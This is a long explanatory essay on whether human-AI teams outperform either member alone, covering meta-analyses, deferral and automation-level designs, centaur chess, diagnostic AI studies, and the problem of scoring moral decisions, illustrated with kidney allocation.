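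The researchers had to exclude tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, since such tasks give no separate scores to compare. But Akata and colleagues define hybrid intelligence as including goals that neither can reach alone. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about ordinary tasks that either could do, but it doesn't provide any about the programme's most ambitious claim.

### Could people have learned when to trust the AI?

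In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues, a group led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 studies and found that a typical participant attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave outcome feedback, showing participants the correct answer as they went along.

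Berger and colleagues again compared the team with its better member, separating studies with feedback from those without. The 95 per cent intervals are in brackets.

| Comparisons | Without feedback (*g*) | With feedback (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| Only those with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that an explanation helps mainly when people can check over time whether the AI deserves their trust. This would also explain the earlier finding that explanations have no effect on average, since they would help in some studies and do harm in others.

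The evidence is weak, however. Both estimates with feedback have intervals that include zero, and the one for feedback with explanations rests on only 24 comparisons. The results are also correlational, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Teams in the studies with feedback may have done better for another reason, such as an easier task. Berger and colleagues say that experiments need to vary feedback directly.

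In the three studies with data for each case, participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This brings a team up to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI, people also have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

Feedback is also much easier to give in a laboratory than at work. Nearly all the comparisons that included feedback came from experiments that gave it after every case. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a shadow was a tumour, and nobody is told the correct answer to a contested moral question.

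### The same pattern with generative AI

The 2024 collection covers studies only up to mid-2023, and these mostly used older programs that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, is a meta-analysis that updates itself and covers only experiments with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. As of October 2026 it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 collection.

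People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. The basic pattern has therefore not changed, even with much more capable machines.

The second number is based on far fewer comparisons than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955, from 54 experiments, include a score for the AI alone. Researchers who want to know whether AI helps people often do not measure how the AI performs by itself, so there are many studies of augmentation but still few of complementarity.

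Teams did better against both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more when the AI gave explanations, although explanations had made no significant difference in 2024. The researchers treat both results as ideas to test in new experiments, because they did not correct for testing many factors at once.

AI agents did most of the work on this update, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. A model from a different company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted numbers. The researchers' own checks were equally small. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

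### People, AI and teams on the same questions

Two projects from 2026 show more closely where the gains are lost. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put 1,586 questions to GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and to people recruited online. The questions tested specialist knowledge, fact-finding, understanding of long texts and detection of deception. The researchers used some of the questions to set rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, and tested the rules on the other 952.

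The AI got 68.9 per cent of the test questions right, and the majority answer from the people was right on 49.9 per cent. Using rules to choose between these answers based on confidence raised the score to 69.3 per cent, about four questions more than the AI alone. Even a perfect choice would have reached only about 78 per cent, because the majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. The rules achieved almost none of this possible gain because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

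For the questions on which the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues also tried showing people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7, a lead of less than one question out of the 122 tested. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the AI's answer was wrong, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

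A follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), covers 3,957 items from six areas relevant to AI safety. The AI alone was right on 65.3 per cent. Small committees of people working without AI were right on another 12.7 per cent that the AI got wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have given 78.0 per cent. No method the researchers tried achieved this consistently, and people who had the AI's assistance corrected fewer of its errors. Still, pairing people with either of two leading models gave a higher possible accuracy than pairing the two models with each other. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people and machines differ more in their mistakes than two machines do.

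Most of these participants were not experts, and better-informed people would probably catch more of the AI's errors.

### Where AI alone is far ahead of experts

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 very difficult published cases, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist doctors. On 325 emergency cases, the scores were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent.

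The doctors could consult reference materials but worked individually. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, the study did not include the specialists and medical teams who would usually handle cases this difficult. In the first version of the study, doctors had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues to consult, and The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* gives their score as 19.9 per cent. Access to references may explain some of the rise to 36.1 per cent, but the AI's lead remained very large.

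The study reported no results for doctors using the AI, so it cannot show whether a team would have beaten the system. A rough calculation suggests that would be hard. If the doctors' and the system's errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right in about 180 of the 304 difficult cases, and the doctor would be the one who was right in only 18 of those. The doctor would have to pick out all 18 to raise the score from 83 to 89 per cent.

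The AI's advantage does not seem to be limited to simulated patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which an AI model diagnosed real patients more accurately than doctors did.

### Centaur chess

Chess has the longest record of human-machine partnership. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player chooses moves with a computer's help. Players came to call a human-computer pair a centaur. In an online tournament in 2005, two amateurs skilled with chess software finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. In 2017, a chess program won a major tournament of this kind and the best centaur came third, although people often cite chess as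 proof that the partnership lasts.

Centaur chess survives mainly in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023), who had just won the 32nd world championship, describes how programs that use neural networks changed the game. Edwards used to win by finding moves that earlier programs missed, including one against the reigning Russian champion in 2017. After the neural-network programs arrived, Edwards took the world title with only two wins, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game of that final, Edwards spent dozens of moves on a slow plan that the programs could not search far enough ahead to find, but the game still ended in a draw.

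Since then, winning has become almost impossible. A player in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counts 126 draws and no wins in the 33rd world championship, which began in 2022, and 136 draws and one win in the 2024 candidates' tournament. The one win followed a blunder that was apparently a human mistake, since the move was not among the program's top five suggestions.

These counts come from a forum post, and even if they are exact, draws do not prove that people add nothing. Two perfect players would probably draw every game, so people have little room to improve on a nearly perfect program. A proper test would match a strong correspondence player using a program against the same program running alone. Still, chess shows that a partnership can succeed for years and then lose its advantage without the people getting any worse.

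### What is left of the partnership premise

Experiments have found that people and machines have different strengths. Even people without special expertise correctly answer some questions that a current AI gets wrong. But teams have seldom turned those strengths into better joint results, because so far neither people nor confidence scores reliably identify those questions.

Some teams therefore achieve complementarity on some tasks, most often when the person is the stronger member. As AI improves, there will be fewer such tasks. Dividing the work and giving people feedback may both help, but no direct experiment has yet shown that either produces complementarity in general.

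Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure for some decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few disastrous errors could be worth including even if the team is slightly less accurate overall. Suppose an AI misses 5 tumours in 1,000 scans, and a doctor who checks its work catches 4 of them but wrongly calls back 20 healthy patients. The team makes 16 more errors than the AI alone, but most patients would still prefer it.

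## Ways of dividing a decision between a person and a machine

In most of the experiments so far, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the decision. Designers can change who decides, whether the person can override the machine, which cases each handles, who judges first, and what the machine shows.

### Who decides, and who can override

The usual vocabulary for dividing decisions between people and machines comes from engineers who studied cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over each stage to a different degree. They use a ten-level scale to describe how much of the choice of action is automated.

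| Level | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides without help |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its choice if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked |
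| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | The computer acts without involving the person |

A hospital could let a program measure a tumour and estimate its growth without human help, have it recommend a treatment at level 4, and leave the operation entirely to a surgeon.

At level 5 the person is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and at level 6 they are a switch. If a tired doctor ignores the screen, the treatment does not start at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the doctor can at most undo what the computer has already done.

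When mistakes could have serious consequences, Parasuraman and colleagues advise more caution about automating decisions than about automating the gathering and analysis of information. People who only supervise a machine tend to stop checking it, lose track of the situation and lose their skills, so they are badly prepared to take over when it fails.

The scale does not help with a mixed set of cases. A hospital might want level 10 for obvious scans and level 1 for doubtful ones, and it would then need a rule for telling them apart.

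### Which cases go to whom

Deferral means passing a case from the machine to a person, or from a person to the machine, by a fixed or learned rule. The simplest rule sends a person the cases where the machine's confidence is lowest. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) object in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores the person's accuracy, which may be even lower on those cases. Their alternative, learning to defer, takes into account both the machine's mistakes and the person's.

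A doctor might get 80 of 100 diagnoses right and a program 85, but the program might struggle with patients who have had surgery.

| Patients | Number | Program wrong | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier surgery | 60 | 3 | 12 |
| Earlier surgery | 40 | 12 | 8 |

Let *s* be 1 for a case that the system passes to the doctor and 0 for a case that it keeps. The loss of the whole system, added up over all cases, is

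*L*(system) = Σ [(1 − *s*) × *L*(model) + *s* × *L*(person)]

The total loss counts each case once, using the loss of whoever handles it. If the program passes the 40 surgery patients to the doctor, they make 3 + 8 = 11 errors between them, fewer than the 15 the program would make alone or the 20 the doctor would make alone.

Now suppose 4 of the doctor's 20 errors were among the patients without surgery and 16 among those with it. Passing the surgery patients to the doctor would then produce 3 + 16 = 19 errors, and the program should handle every case. The program's confidence is the same as before, so we cannot tell from confidence alone which rule is right.

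Designers can also add a penalty for each case the machine passes to a person, to account for the person's time. With the errors in the table, the doctor reads 40 scans to prevent 4 errors, so deferral is worthwhile only if the penalty for reading a scan is less than a tenth of the penalty for an error.

Training such a system is hard because *s* can only be 0 or 1, while the usual training methods adjust a model in many small steps. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solve this by treating "pass" as an extra answer. A diagnostic model would choose between "ill", "healthy" and "pass to the doctor". Training rewards it for the correct diagnosis and also, on cases the doctor got right, for passing. They prove that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule, which is to pass on a case whenever the doctor is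 more likely than the model to get it right.

The training data must contain the details of each past case, the person's own answer and the correct answer. Because the data record all three together, the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule the method out. But a doctor may have read only some of the scans in the data, and a new doctor will make different mistakes. The method also assumes that people judge the cases passed to them as they judged the old ones, but someone who receives only difficult cases may work differently.

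### Passing cases on, or showing the AI's output every time

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, economists at MIT and the Wharton School, studied this last problem in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). They paid people recruited online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. An AI fact-checker, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, gave each statement a calibrated probability of being true.

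Their method needs only one curve, *V*(*x*), which shows how often people judge correctly when the screen displays the probability *x*. An AI that answers alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The best available accuracy on a case is therefore

max{*V*(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x*}

To estimate the curve, the economists had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each. When the screen showed an AI probability of 0.5, people were right 62 per cent of the time, when the AI alone would have been right half the time. When it showed 0.81, they were right about 79 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had followed the AI. Because people improved accuracy when the AI was unsure and reduced it when the AI was confident, the best design let the AI decide alone below 0.33 and above 0.69 and gave people the rest.

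The economists then tested five arrangements on 2,000 other people. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those nobody had to read.

| Arrangement | Accuracy (%) | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3 | 0 |
| People alone | 68.9 | 48 |
| People see the AI's probability every time | 72.3 | 45 |
| People see one of three probabilities (low, middle, high) | 72.5 | 45 |
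| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest unaided | 74.7 | 16 |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest with its probability | 74.9 | 20 |

Splitting the cases between people and the AI gave the best results and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's probability on the doubtful cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Across 1,000 statements, the most accurate arrangement got about 16 more right than the AI alone and took about five and a half hours of human work.

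People who could override the AI on every statement did no better than the AI alone, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29 per cent were true. The economists calculate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would have added only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so professionals may need a different approach from amateurs.

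Because the curve describes people rather than the AI, the economists could also estimate what would happen with a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, got 86.4 per cent of the statements right when working alone with web search. The best division would still give people 13.9 per cent of the statements, but would improve accuracy by only 0.4 points. Showing people the model's probability every time would lower accuracy to 83.0 per cent. These predictions rest on how people responded in 2024 and on an imperfect answer key. When the economists checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

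The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the number they see. This was nearly true, although people working alone did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people. A rule based only on the AI's confidence also could not identify the surgery patients as a group that the doctor reads better, whereas learning to defer could.

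### Who judges first

Overreliance means accepting a machine's wrong output when one's own judgement would have been right. Feedback may teach people when to trust an AI, but designers can also change how people make the decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. They tried three ways of making people think first. In one, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. In another, they had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

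The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the photographs. The table gives the percentage of meals for which people chose the right one.

| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
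| Meals the AI got wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

Making people think first more than tripled their accuracy on meals the AI got wrong, though they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. It also reduced how often they followed the wrong suggestion, from 64 to 48 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that accuracy fell on meals the AI got right, by a rough calculation from 72 to 67 per cent. This kind of friction therefore suits tasks in which missing a machine's error is worse than rejecting a correct answer.

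The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for an answer first over a delay. However, a delay would leave a doctor who reads 60 scans a day waiting for half an hour in total. Participants rated the complexity of the designs that made them think at 2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 when the suggestion appeared at once. People generally liked and trusted the AI less in the conditions where they caught more of its mistakes.

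The benefit also varied between people. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, people who enjoy demanding thought improved from 2 to 11 per cent on meals the AI got wrong. Others improved from 3 to 6 per cent, which could have been due to chance.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

A person who is asked to answer first still sees the machine's recommendation afterwards. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes leaving the recommendation out, an approach it calls evaluative AI. The tool may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The person then picks a hypothesis, and the tool shows the evidence for and against it, comparing it with a rival hypothesis if necessary. The person decides what to examine next and when to stop.

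*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to photographs of skin. A user can choose a possible diagnosis and see which visible features count for it and which against. The tool scores each feature by its weight of evidence, the logarithm of how many times more common the feature is when the diagnosis is right than when it is wrong. If an uneven border appears in 60 per cent of melanomas and 15 per cent of harmless moles, the ratio is 4 and the border counts in favour of melanoma. If an even colour appears in 10 per cent of melanomas and 40 per cent of harmless moles, the ratio is 1/4 and the colour counts equally strongly against. If the two features are independent, their weights cancel out. A doctor who sees both features can notice this conflict, which a single probability would hide, and take a closer look.

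In experiments reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), evaluative AI made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI than either a recommendation or an explanation alone. However, people using it were slightly more likely than those given recommendations to reject help they should have accepted. Weighing the evidence it provides also takes more effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a recommendation for that reason. It suggests using evaluative AI for decisions with serious consequences, when the person is accountable and has time to explore.

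### Help that changes from case to case

If each design has its own drawbacks, a system might choose between them as it goes along. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that chooses among four options: no help, an explanation only, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation on request. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for an imaginary person, such as a cook who wants to become more flexible.

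The researchers first gave 142 people random kinds of help. From these records, the system learned which kind worked best in each of 64 situations, defined by the topic, the person's knowledge, their enjoyment of demanding thought, and whether the AI was right. Its reward was

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

where *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, *d* is 1 if they later answer a related question correctly without help, and λ sets how much learning matters compared with immediate accuracy.

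When the researchers set λ to 0 to favour accuracy, the system improved people's accuracy in two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. In the first, people who enjoy demanding thought scored 75 per cent with the system and 59 per cent without it, while the AI alone scored 71 per cent. In the second, people less inclined to demanding thought scored 77 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the AI. The version designed for learning taught people more than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people less inclined to demanding thought. That group clicked to see the AI's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others.

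The accuracy results look better than they are because, in the experiments, the system had access to whether the AI was right. Harvard's engineering school describes it as taking account of how confident the AI is. The system learned mainly to show good recommendations and withhold bad ones. With only two options, a system with this information could have reversed the AI's wrong answers and scored 100 per cent without the person. The experiments show that the right kind of help depends on the case and the user, but they do not yet show that a system can identify it from an AI's imperfect confidence.

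### A notation for arrangements

An arrangement with several steps needs a fuller description than a level from 1 to 10. Team design patterns describe such arrangements with a short text and a diagram of who does what. The idea comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who noticed in the 1970s that recurring problems tend to have similar solutions. For example, every upstairs bathroom needs sound foundations, pipes and safe wiring, even though no two houses are the same. A pattern records the reusable part of the solution.

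Van Stijn's (2021) master's thesis at VU Amsterdam, *Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, presents patterns for a digital assistant for type 2 diabetes. The patterns cover reducing harmful bias in the assistant's model and sharing patients' data with health workers and developers. Earlier patterns for moral decisions mostly showed how to allocate tasks, and van Stijn also wanted to include what people have to think about to do those tasks.

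Such a pattern must settle who does each part of the work. Suppose the assistant underestimates the risk for patients from a minority group. Somebody has to compare the error rates of different groups, judge whether the difference is unfair, choose a remedy and change the model. In one possible arrangement, the machine compares the error rates and calculates how each remedy would affect each group, while a doctor judges whether the difference is unfair and chooses the remedy. In another, the doctor sets an acceptable difference in advance and the machine corrects itself whenever the difference exceeds that limit. The second arrangement saves time, but the doctor makes the moral judgement once, before seeing any of the patients it will affect. Drawing the two arrangements side by side makes this difference in timing easy to notice.

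Van Stijn surveyed researchers from several disciplines and concluded that they could understand and use the patterns. The survey did not test whether a clinic would make better decisions by using them. Researchers are still developing the notation. VU Amsterdam's list of contributions to the 2026 conference in Brussels includes a health care pattern that takes account of patients' consent.

### Three designs for one kidney

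In the kidney case, A would gain 12 years of life and has waited 2 years, while B would gain 8 and has waited 5. B ranks higher if a year of waiting counts for more than 4/3 years of gained life.

**Deferral.** Nobody can calculate the system loss for the choice between A and B, because the choice has no established correct answer. A hospital could treat its committee's past choices as correct, but an "error" would then only mean a departure from those choices. People could instead set the rule for deferring themselves. Suppose the committee agrees that a year of waiting is worth between half a year and two years of gained life. At the lower value A scores 13 and B 10.5, and at the higher value A scores 16 and B 18. The ranking changes within the agreed range, so the system passes the case to a doctor. If B had waited only 2 years, A would come first at every value in the range and the system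 could decide alone. The agreed range is itself a moral choice, and it determines which patients a doctor considers.

**Answer first.** The doctor chooses B before seeing any output. The program then shows its forecasts and that choosing B makes sense only if a year of waiting is worth more than 16 months of gained life. If the doctor's choice last month implied that a year of waiting was worth less than 12 months, the program can show that too. The doctor may then change either judgement, or find a difference between the cases that justifies both. It can be hard to tell whether a doctor who changes an answer has corrected an inconsistency or given in to the program, because no score can show whether the second answer is better than the first.

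In **evaluative AI**, the program shows the doctor reasons for and against an option without ranking the options. If the doctor asks about giving the kidney to A, it shows that A is expected to benefit for four more years than B but has waited three fewer years. Weight of evidence can support the forecasts, because records show how long similar patients lived. No record shows in which past cases it was true that a patient *should* receive the kidney, so the program can list moral reasons but has no data for weighing them. If the list omits that B waited so long because the hospital lost a referral letter, the doctor may never ask whether that should count.

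## What counts as a good answer to a contested moral question

In the kidney case, no score could show whether the doctor's second choice was better than the first. This is a problem for the whole premise of hybrid intelligence when the question is moral. A short argument shows why:

1. A team achieves complementarity when its answers are closer to the correct ones than either member's answers are.
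2. Contested moral questions have no agreed correct answers.
3. So the claim that a human-AI team judges contested moral questions better than either member alone has no settled meaning.

If the argument works, people who claim that hybrid teams make better moral decisions have to explain what they mean by "better". It does not show that such teams are useless or that moral questions have no answers.

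### Testing the premises

The premise about correct answers is slightly too strong. Ferrario and colleagues point out that researchers can replace the loss in the definition with another objective, such as a payoff, and keep the rest. A hospital could prefer whichever arrangement adds the most years of life through its transplants, without knowing the correct answer in each case. But a hospital that counts only years of life assumes that waiting time doesn't matter. A comparison therefore still needs a standard, and part of the moral disagreement is about which standard to use.

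People can disagree about a question that has an answer, so the argument above needs to claim only that contested moral questions have no agreed answer key. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) go further in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*. They argue that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics, meaning a set of test cases and a metric for scoring them, and that attempts to do so rest on unstated assumptions about whether ethics is objective.

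It also leaves out uncontested moral questions. No reasonable person thinks a surgeon may take a kidney from a sleeping patient without asking. Researchers could score a team on a thousand such questions, but a hospital is unlikely to need much help with them.

### Which parts of the kidney decision have an answer key

In the United States, every adult on the kidney waiting list receives an estimated post-transplant survival score. The score runs from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) from HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees transplants. Patients with low scores can expect more years from a long-lasting kidney. The inputs include age and diabetes.

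Researchers can check a score like this against actual survival. *Temporal validation of the Australian estimated post-transplant survival score* does so for Australia's version, using data on 6,402 recipients. The score was well calibrated, with predicted survival matching observed survival in every risk group. It was only moderately good at distinguishing between patients, with a C statistic of 0.69. Given two recipients, it correctly picks the one who will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A doctor and a program could try to beat that figure together, and complementarity would have its ordinary meaning.

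How much waiting should count is a different kind of question, because no later event can show which answer was right. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports how 431 people, most of them transplant professionals, answered it for the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States. They compared patient profiles two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). Overall, they preferred a patient who was an excellent match for a long-lasting kidney to one who had waited 10 to 15 years. The weights differed between groups such as patients and hospital staff.

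Even here, some of the reasons people gave were factual. One respondent favoured the long-waiting patient because such a patient is more likely to die if passed over. Another favoured the well-matched patient because a longer-lasting transplant postpones the need for the next one. Doctors can check both predictions. If records showed that long-waiting patients faced no extra risk, the first respondent would have a reason to switch sides without changing their values.

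The network has tried to keep the two kinds of question apart. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes a plan to give each patient a single score built from ten attributes, including waiting time and expected survival. A committee sets the goals, and modellers at MIT and the national transplant registry calculate how different weights would affect patients. In September 2023 the network's board added goals, such as reducing the number of donated kidneys that go unused. Weights that were best for the old goals might no longer be best, even if every forecast behind them was correct.

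### Disagreements about facts, concepts and values

Suppose two doctors disagree about who should get the kidney. They may disagree only because they expect different outcomes. If one of them doubts that patient B would gain 8 years, better data could end the dispute.

People who all want an organ allocation to be fair may mean different things by "fair". OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution* separates utility, the greatest net benefit to the community, from equity, a fair pattern in how benefits are distributed, but this leaves open which patterns are fair. HRSA's *Ethical Principles of Pediatric Organ Allocation* discusses several arguments for giving children priority. The "fair innings" argument gives people who have had fewer years of life a stronger claim to more. The "maximin" principle gives priority to whoever is worst off, who might be a very sick adult. The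 "prudential lifespan" account is based on how a sensible person would spread medical care over their own whole life.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called concepts like this "essentially contested", and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. People use these words as praise, and each word covers several features that people can reasonably rank in different orders, so agreeing on definitions does not end the argument. The two doctors could agree to use "fair" for one idea and "just" for the other, and they would still disagree about which idea should decide who gets the kidney.

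Finally, the doctors may disagree about values. They may accept the same forecasts and understand each other perfectly, yet give waiting a different weight. Existing rules combine all three kinds of disagreement. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that the country ranks kidney patients mainly by waiting time, but heart, liver and lung patients by urgency. This is partly because dialysis keeps many kidney patients alive while they wait, but that fact does not determine how much a year on dialysis should count.

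A human-AI team can measurably improve its forecasts. It can also find out that two people are using a word differently, because there is a fact about what each of them means. Anyone who claims that the team does better on disagreements about values has to choose a standard for judging the answers, and moral philosophy offers four main candidates.

### A moral truth independent of opinion

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the definition of complementarity works as before, and a team does better when more of its verdicts are true. But nobody has a list of the true verdicts, so researchers have to use substitutes.

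Some have used moral dilemmas as test questions with set answers. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that this misunderstands what thought experiments are for. In one famous case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people would divert the trolley but refuse to push, although both actions sacrifice one person to save five. Philosophers use the pair to ask what explains the difference, and that question has no agreed answer.

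Others score the reasoning instead of the verdict. For each of the 1,000 dilemmas in the MoReBench benchmark, professional philosophers wrote a checklist of what a good analysis should consider. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined language models' rather poor results on the benchmark. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models scored between 68 and 72 per cent when they wrote an ordinary analysis. When asked to write the checklists themselves, as the philosophers had, the models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points.

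The philosophers and the models also each found points that the other had missed. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers', counting a human point again for each model that missed it. A philosopher and a model together would therefore raise more points than either alone, and complementarity needs this kind of difference.

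However, a longer list of considerations does not guarantee a better decision, and a language model helped to judge which points were unique. Four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, so the test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores for the same answers by an average of 18 points.

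The history of slavery shows a problem with this standard. If a panel of learned Europeans had written the answer key in 1700, many of them would have marked the condemnation of slavery as a mistake. A realist can reply, with good reason, that slavery was still wrong and the panel's key was false, but then a high score would have shown only that a team agreed with the panel.

### The person's own considered judgement

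A less ambitious standard is the answer the person would give after proper reflection. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described going back and forth between judgements about particular cases and general principles, revising either until they fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium. The doctor who finds that last month's choice implied a different value for waiting time has begun this process.

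Researchers could ask the doctor to reconsider each case some weeks later, after hearing the strongest objections and without a reminder of the original answer. The team does better than the doctor alone if more of its decisions match these reconsidered answers. The doctor alone will not score 100 per cent, because people's quick judgements often differ from their considered ones.

Some parts of reflection have right and wrong answers. *Position* (2026) separates the question of what an AI model values from the question of whether it can work out what those values require in practice. For example, if a program accepts that a year of waiting is worth two years of gained life, it should put patient B first. Recommending A would then be a mistake, whatever the right value of waiting may be. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly proposes testing the structure of a model's moral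 judgements before anyone decides which values it should have, because human answer keys do not suit a society with many values.

Consistency is not enough, though. A doctor might believe, after long reflection and without contradiction, that patients from one ethnic group deserve fewer kidneys. A team that faithfully acted on this belief would get a perfect score. A team could also raise its score by persuading the person to agree with it.

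### Agreement among those affected

The standard could instead be whether the people affected by a decision accept it. Researchers would ask patients, families and staff, and a team would do better if more of them accepted its decisions than accepted those of the doctor or the program alone.

The answer depends heavily on whom the researchers ask. In Larkin's exercise, 65 per cent of the participants worked in transplant hospitals, 10 per cent were patients and 1 per cent were from the general public or other groups. The simple average therefore leaned towards the views of professionals, and Larkin also gives an average that weights six groups equally. The report includes a reminder to the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey.

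This standard is awkward when everyone else has a reason to ignore a minority. Some patients would reject almost any donor's kidney, so a suitable one may come up only once in many years. Suppose 95 of the 100 patients on a list can take most kidneys and 5 can take hardly any. The 95 would wait a little less if the hospital stopped reserving rare matches for the 5, and they could easily outvote them. The participants in the American exercise put the hard-to-match patient ahead of the well-matched one, but under this standard the opposite choice would also have counted as a good answer.

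### A fair procedure

When people cannot agree on the outcome of a moral decision, such as which patient should receive a kidney, they may still agree on how to make it. Even without knowing who should receive the kidney, a hospital can check whether a team applied the same published rule to everyone, gave reasons and heard appeals. It can also change a detail that should not matter, such as a patient's name, and see whether the decision changes.

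People's opinion of a procedure is a weaker measure. The National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) cites a 2019 survey in which two thirds of Americans questioned said the transplant system distributes organs fairly, but about half did not trust it to give poor people and minority patients an equal chance.

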